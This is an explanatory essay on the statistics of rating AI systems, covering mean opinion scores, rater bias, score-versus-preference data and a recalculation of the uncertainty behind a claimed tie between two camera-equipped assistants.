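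A's average will be at least as high as B's, however the labels are spaced, if A has at least as large a share of ratings as B at "fair" or better, at "good" or better, and so on up the scale. Researchers can check this quickly, but readers can't unless the paper gives the full distribution of scores. Seufert (2020), in *Statistical methods and models based on quality of experience distributions*, argues that averages of ordered categories can mislead and recommends working with the whole distribution instead. Hoßfeld, Heegaard and colleagues, in *QoE Beyond the MOS*, add that even a valid average isn't enough for many purposes.

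An average of 3.33 could come from an assistant that gets two 3s for every 4 and is always passable, or from one that gets seven 5s for every five 1s, and so is excellent more than half the time and useless otherwise. A buyer would want to know which, but Kim and colleagues publish only averages. Extreme averages do limit what the individual scores could have been. For the earbuds to average 1.7 on the paintbrush question, at least about 30% of raters must have given the lowest score. For the glasses to average 4.5, at least about half must have given the highest.

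Pieper and Voran defend the average. They start from the axiom that as more people vote, the mean of their votes approaches the true quality of the thing rated. Generous and harsh votes then cancel out, and researchers can calculate the likely error of an average. They also point out that researchers can support alternatives to the mean only with simulations and robustness checks, since true quality can't be observed. That is a fair point, but the axiom comes close to defining true quality as the average of everyone's votes, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that the labels are evenly spaced.

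The dispute probably matters little for most comparisons. If one assistant beats another by a full point, few plausible spacings of the rating scale would reverse the result. The dispute matters more for a claim that two assistants are equal, because a small change in spacing is enough to turn a tie into a lead for either one.

Individual scores are also rough. *The Accuracy of Subjects in a Quality Experiment* (Janowski and Pinson, 2015) discusses several experiments in which people rated the same clips more than once, and no one exactly repeated their earlier scores. Whole-number scores further limit accuracy when there are few votes. Pieper and Voran give the example of a file whose true quality is 3.30. A single vote must miss by at least 0.30 and the average of two votes by at least 0.20, but the average of three can come within about 0.03.

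### The same system can lose a point in better company

Scores also depend on what else the raters see. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured this effect with 187 sources of speech, mostly synthesisers, that listeners had already rated in one large test. They ran four more tests with new listeners, using only the best 93, 46, 23 and 11 sources.

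In the original test, none of the top 11, five of which were recordings of real people, received a score of 1. When new listeners heard only those 11, they gave many 1s, and the score of the worst one fell by 1.28 points. The largest rise in any of the tests was 0.15. Listeners had stretched the scale to cover whatever they were hearing, but they kept some sense of absolute quality and still gave high scores more often than low ones.

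The narrower range also made differences easier to detect. Among the top 11 systems, 2 of the 55 pairs had a statistically significant difference in the original test, compared with 25 in the new one. Some of that increase may be spurious, because Cooper and Yamagishi used a statistical test that assumes ratings are independent, and each system's 384 ratings in the new test came from just 24 listeners, who gave 16 each. But the wide range in the original test had clearly pushed the best systems' scores closer together.

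This makes scores from different studies very hard to compare. Cooper and Yamagishi note that one speech synthesiser, Tacotron 2, scored 4.53 in a 2018 paper, 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. The studies differed in many ways, but better rivals in the later ones may well have lowered its score without the software getting any worse. Similarly, Egocentric Co-Pilot's 4.70 and the VueBuds earbuds' 3.33 don't show which assistant is better. The ITU standard *Mean opinion score interpretation and reporting* (2016) covers how researchers should present such averages.

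Within the VueBuds form, the same raters answered the same questions about both devices, so the drift affects both, but it could still have widened the gaps between their scores. Raters saw only two answers about the paintbrushes, one right and one off by one, and may have given "six" a 1 because it was the worse of the two. If a third assistant had mistaken the brushes for spoons, "six" might have earned a 3. The earbuds' deficit on that question would then have been much smaller, and the overall result would have leaned in their favor.

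*Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating synthetic speech, reports that scores for such speech bunch near the top of the scale as systems improve. Egocentric Co-Pilot's scores have the same problem.

### HelpSteer2-Preference: scoring first, then choosing

Researchers can see what scores miss by asking the same people to score answers and choose between them. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA did this with text answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They wanted data for training reward models, which predict how much people will like an answer.

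For each request, three to five raters read two answers and scored each on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better answer, using six options from "first much better" to "second much better". Wang and colleagues left out a tie option to make raters commit to a preference, though raters could declare both answers invalid.

To get one verdict for each pair, the researchers numbered the raters' choices from −3 to 3, averaged the three most similar and rounded to a whole number. They discarded the 10% of pairs on which even those three choices were far apart. For 22% of the pairs the verdict was zero, because the raters disagreed about which answer was better.

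Raters' choices mostly matched their scores. The correlation between preference and the gap in helpfulness scores was 0.90, though raters chose just after scoring and may have wanted to be consistent. When the two helpfulness scores were equal, raters still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that choosing distinguishes between answers more finely than scoring does.

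That is very likely true, but the 45.5% overstates it. If two answers are equally good and raters toss a coin between the two "slightly better" options, three raters will all agree one time in four. With four raters, at least three will agree 62.5% of the time. With five, at least three will always agree, so keeping the three most similar choices produces a "consistent preference" every time. The scores also seem to have been rounded, in which case a 2.7 and a 3.3 would both count as 3, and the rounding may have removed a difference that was present in the raters' scores. Agreement between raters was only moderate before trimming, with a weighted kappa of 0.49, and rose to 0.84 afterward. A better test would be to show the equal-scoring pairs to new raters and see whether they prefer the same answers.

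Raters preferred the second answer more often than the first, in 41.6% of tasks against 36.5%. They also scored it as more helpful more often, in 39.3% of tasks against 33.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that raters may favour the answer they read last, or that stronger models may have written the second answer more often. The agreement between scores and choices doesn't show which explanation is right, since either cause would affect both.

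The strength of the preferences is a better clue. Most of the lean towards the second answer is in the "slightly better" verdicts, which went to the second answer 18.5% of the time and to the first 14.8%. Among stronger preferences, the second answer led by only 23.1% to 21.7%. If the lean came from stronger models being placed second, it should have been at least as large among these stronger preferences. Raters seem more likely to have settled close calls in favour of the answer they had just read, although a list of which model wrote each answer would be more convincing. If position explains the whole lean, the second answer gains about 0.13 in log-odds, which is small.

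### What each method loses

Equal average scores don't guarantee an evenly split vote. Suppose 80 out of 100 raters give answers A and B a 4 each, ten give A a 5 and B a 4, and the other ten do the reverse. Both answers average 4.1. But if 60 of the 80 who scored them equally would pick A if they had to choose, A wins the vote 70 to 30. An equality claim based on scores alone could therefore miss a preference that most users share.

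Votes don't record how much better one answer is than another. On the paintbrush question, the earbuds might have lost nearly every vote even if the glasses' answer had been only slightly but obviously better. In scores, they lost 2.8 points on that question, which cancelled nearly all of their net lead on the other 16. If the same opinions had been counted as votes, the earbuds might well have won overall. Neither result would be wrong. Someone who relies on an assistant to count pills should care about the size of its worst failures, while someone who wants a chatty companion may care more about which answer people usually prefer.

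A graded comparison, such as the five-step one in the clinical tools evaluation, gives some information about how much better one answer was, but not about whether both answers were any good. With two assistants, asking raters to score each answer and then choose between them provides most of the missing information and takes a few extra seconds per item.

### The VueBuds tie, recalculated

Kim and colleagues describe their result as "near-statistical parity", but they report no statistical test of the scores and no measure of how much the scores vary. A test that found no difference wouldn't have shown equality either, because a small study usually fails to detect a difference even when one exists.

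The published figures are enough for a rough calculation. The earbuds' average lead over 17 questions is 0.01, so the leads add up to 0.17. Two of them appear in the text: +1.3 on the cold noodles and −2.8 on the paintbrushes. The other 15 must then add up to

0.17 − 1.3 + 2.8 = 1.67

which is an average of 0.11. The paper shows their individual values only in a chart. The smallest spread they could possibly have is none at all, with every one of them at exactly 0.11. On that assumption, the squared distances from the overall average add up to

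(1.3 − 0.01)² + (−2.8 − 0.01)² + 15 × (0.11 − 0.01)² = 1.66 + 7.90 + 0.15 = 9.71

Dividing by 16 gives a variance of 0.61, and its square root gives a standard deviation of 0.78. The standard error of the average lead is 0.78/√17, or 0.19. For 17 items, a 95% interval extends 2.12 standard errors either side, so the margin is

2.12 × 0.19 = 0.40

The earbuds' true lead could therefore be anywhere from about −0.39 to +0.41. The real interval must be at least about this wide, since the other 15 leads surely weren't identical. If those 15 leads all lie within half a point of zero, the margin is between 0.40 and 0.47. A study with a margin of 0.40 would miss a true lead of 0.3 about two times in three.

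Question 15 accounts for about four fifths of the variation. Without it, the earbuds' lead rises to 2.97/16, or 0.19, and the margin shrinks to perhaps 0.22 if the remaining small leads have a standard deviation of 0.3. The result is then close to a win for the earbuds.

The calculation treats the 17 questions as a random sample from a larger collection that readers care about. The team wrote the questions itself, so the interval is best understood as covering other questions it might have written. The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, although several share an object. If a device that handles an object well in one question tends to handle it well in others, there are effectively fewer than 17 questions and the interval should be wider. Rounding in the published scores could change the margin by about 0.02. The most doubtful assumption is that the average lead follows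 a bell curve, because one question's result is so extreme.

Readers who care only about these 17 questions can ignore the uncertainty that comes from sampling questions, and for them the evidence of a tie is much stronger. But Kim and colleagues present the result as showing that the earbuds answer questions about as well as the glasses, and that claim extends to questions that weren't in the study.

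### Why more raters do not replace more items

A study with 74 raters sounds large, and Kim and colleagues did collect 1,258 pairs of scores. Most of the uncertainty, however, comes from the items. Three things make the average lead uncertain:

variance of the average lead = *U*/*I* + *V*/*R* + *W*/*N*

Here *I* is the number of items, *R* the number of raters and *N* the number of rated pairs. *U* measures how much the true lead varies from item to item, and *V* measures how much raters differ in their general leaning towards one system. *W* is the leftover noise when one rater scores one pair. Adding raters shrinks the second and third terms but not the first.

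*U* is about 0.59, based on the VueBuds figures. *V* and *W* are unpublished, so the next table uses assumed standard deviations of 0.4 and 1.2, which give *V* = 0.16 and *W* = 1.44.

| Design | Items | Raters | Rated pairs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As run | 17 | 74 | 1,258 | 0.195 |
| Ten times the raters | 17 | 740 | 12,580 | 0.187 |
| Ten times the items, 17 for each rater | 170 | 74 | 1,258 | 0.082 |

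Recruiting another 666 people would have barely reduced the error in the overall comparison. Spreading the same 1,258 ratings over 170 questions would have more than halved it, with no extra work for any rater. Only about seven people would have rated each question, so the results for single questions would have been poor. The researchers would also have had to photograph 170 scenes and collect 340 answers.

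Pieper and Voran's equation for the spread of mean opinion scores has the same structure. The variance of the scores across a test equals the average variance of the votes divided by the number of votes per file, plus the variance of true quality across the files. More votes per file shrink the first term but not the second, because some files are better than others, just as one assistant really is better at some questions.

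Cooper and Yamagishi cite a reanalysis of a 2013 speech synthesis contest in which the ranking of the systems changed depending on which sentences were included and how many listeners there were.

### Models with rater and item effects

Researchers who have the individual scores can do better than the rough calculation above. One way is to fit a model to each rater's gap on each item:

gap = *d* + item effect + rater effect ± *p* + noise

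As before, *d* is the true lead of one system and *p* is the advantage of being shown first, added or subtracted depending on the order the rater saw. The item effect is how far the lead on that item differs from *d*, and the rater effect is how much that person leans towards one system. Statisticians call this a mixed model because it estimates *d* and *p* as fixed numbers but treats the items and raters as random draws from larger groups. The uncertainty it gives for *d* therefore includes the variation from sampling both items and raters. The model can also be used when each rater sees only some of the items.

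A rater's general leniency cancels out of the gap between two systems' scores, but the rater's spread of scores does not. A person who gives only 1s and 5s has four times as much influence on the average gap as one who gives only 3s and 4s. *Speech MOS multi-task learning and rater bias correction* (2022) fits a straight line between each rater's scores and the average scores of the same samples, which can correct for this. Repeating the analysis with this correction would show whether a few raters with extreme scores had produced the result.

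### Resampling the questions

A second remedy relies less on bell-curve assumptions. A computer draws 17 questions at random from the 17 in the study, putting each one back after drawing it, so some questions can appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the ratings for each drawn question and calculates the average lead. It repeats this process thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval.

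For the VueBuds figures, with the 15 unpublished leads again set equal, the resulting interval runs from −0.40 to +0.32. Question 15 is missing from about 36% of the draws and appears at least twice in about 26%, so the earbuds' lead varies considerably with how often that question is drawn. The interval extends further down than up because the most extreme item went against the earbuds.

The computer should draw whole questions rather than individual ratings. Drawing ratings would treat 74 opinions about the same paintbrushes as 74 separate pieces of evidence about the devices. With the noise assumed earlier, the margin would come out at about 0.08 instead of 0.40, and the tie would look five times as precise as it is. Questions that share an object should also stay together, so the two about the granola bar would be included or left out together.

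### Testing for equality with a margin set in advance

Unlike either of these methods, an equivalence test requires researchers to decide first how close is close enough. They choose a margin, the largest difference they would still call unimportant, and then test whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. To do this, they calculate a 90% interval for the lead and check that it lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% because the method consists of two tests, one for each direction, each with a 5% error rate. This reverses the usual burden of proof. A study with too few items tends to find "no significant difference" in an ordinary test, which is easy to mistake for equality, but it tends to fail an equivalence test.

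On the most favourable assumption, the 90% interval for VueBuds is −0.32 to +0.34. The table's last column gives the number of items needed for an 80% chance of passing if the devices really were equal and the leads varied as much as they do here.

| Margin, in points | Would VueBuds pass? | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Yes | About 23 |
| 0.3 | No | About 60 |
| 0.2 | No | About 130 |

The study still passes at a margin of 0.5 if the unpublished leads vary, provided that they stay within half a point. In that sense it supports parity. Kim and colleagues hint at such a margin when they call performance comparable on most questions because the gaps were typically under 0.5. But they didn't announce it as a test beforehand, and anyone who picks a margin after seeing the interval can find one that fits. Half a point is also generous, since it is half the distance from "good" to "very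 good", and a product team would probably advertise a gain of that size from a new model.

If the earbuds are cheaper or easier to wear, their makers may only need to show that their answers aren't much worse. That takes only the lower half of the equivalence test. With a margin of 0.2, it would need about 95 items instead of 130. The VueBuds result would still fail, because its lower limit of −0.32 is below −0.2.

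Even a clear pass would apply only to the average. A device that leads by 1.3 on one question and trails by 2.8 on another isn't interchangeable with the other device, even if their totals are close. To claim that the earbuds match the glasses at counting or translation, the researchers would have to set a margin for each kind of question and write enough questions of each kind to test it.
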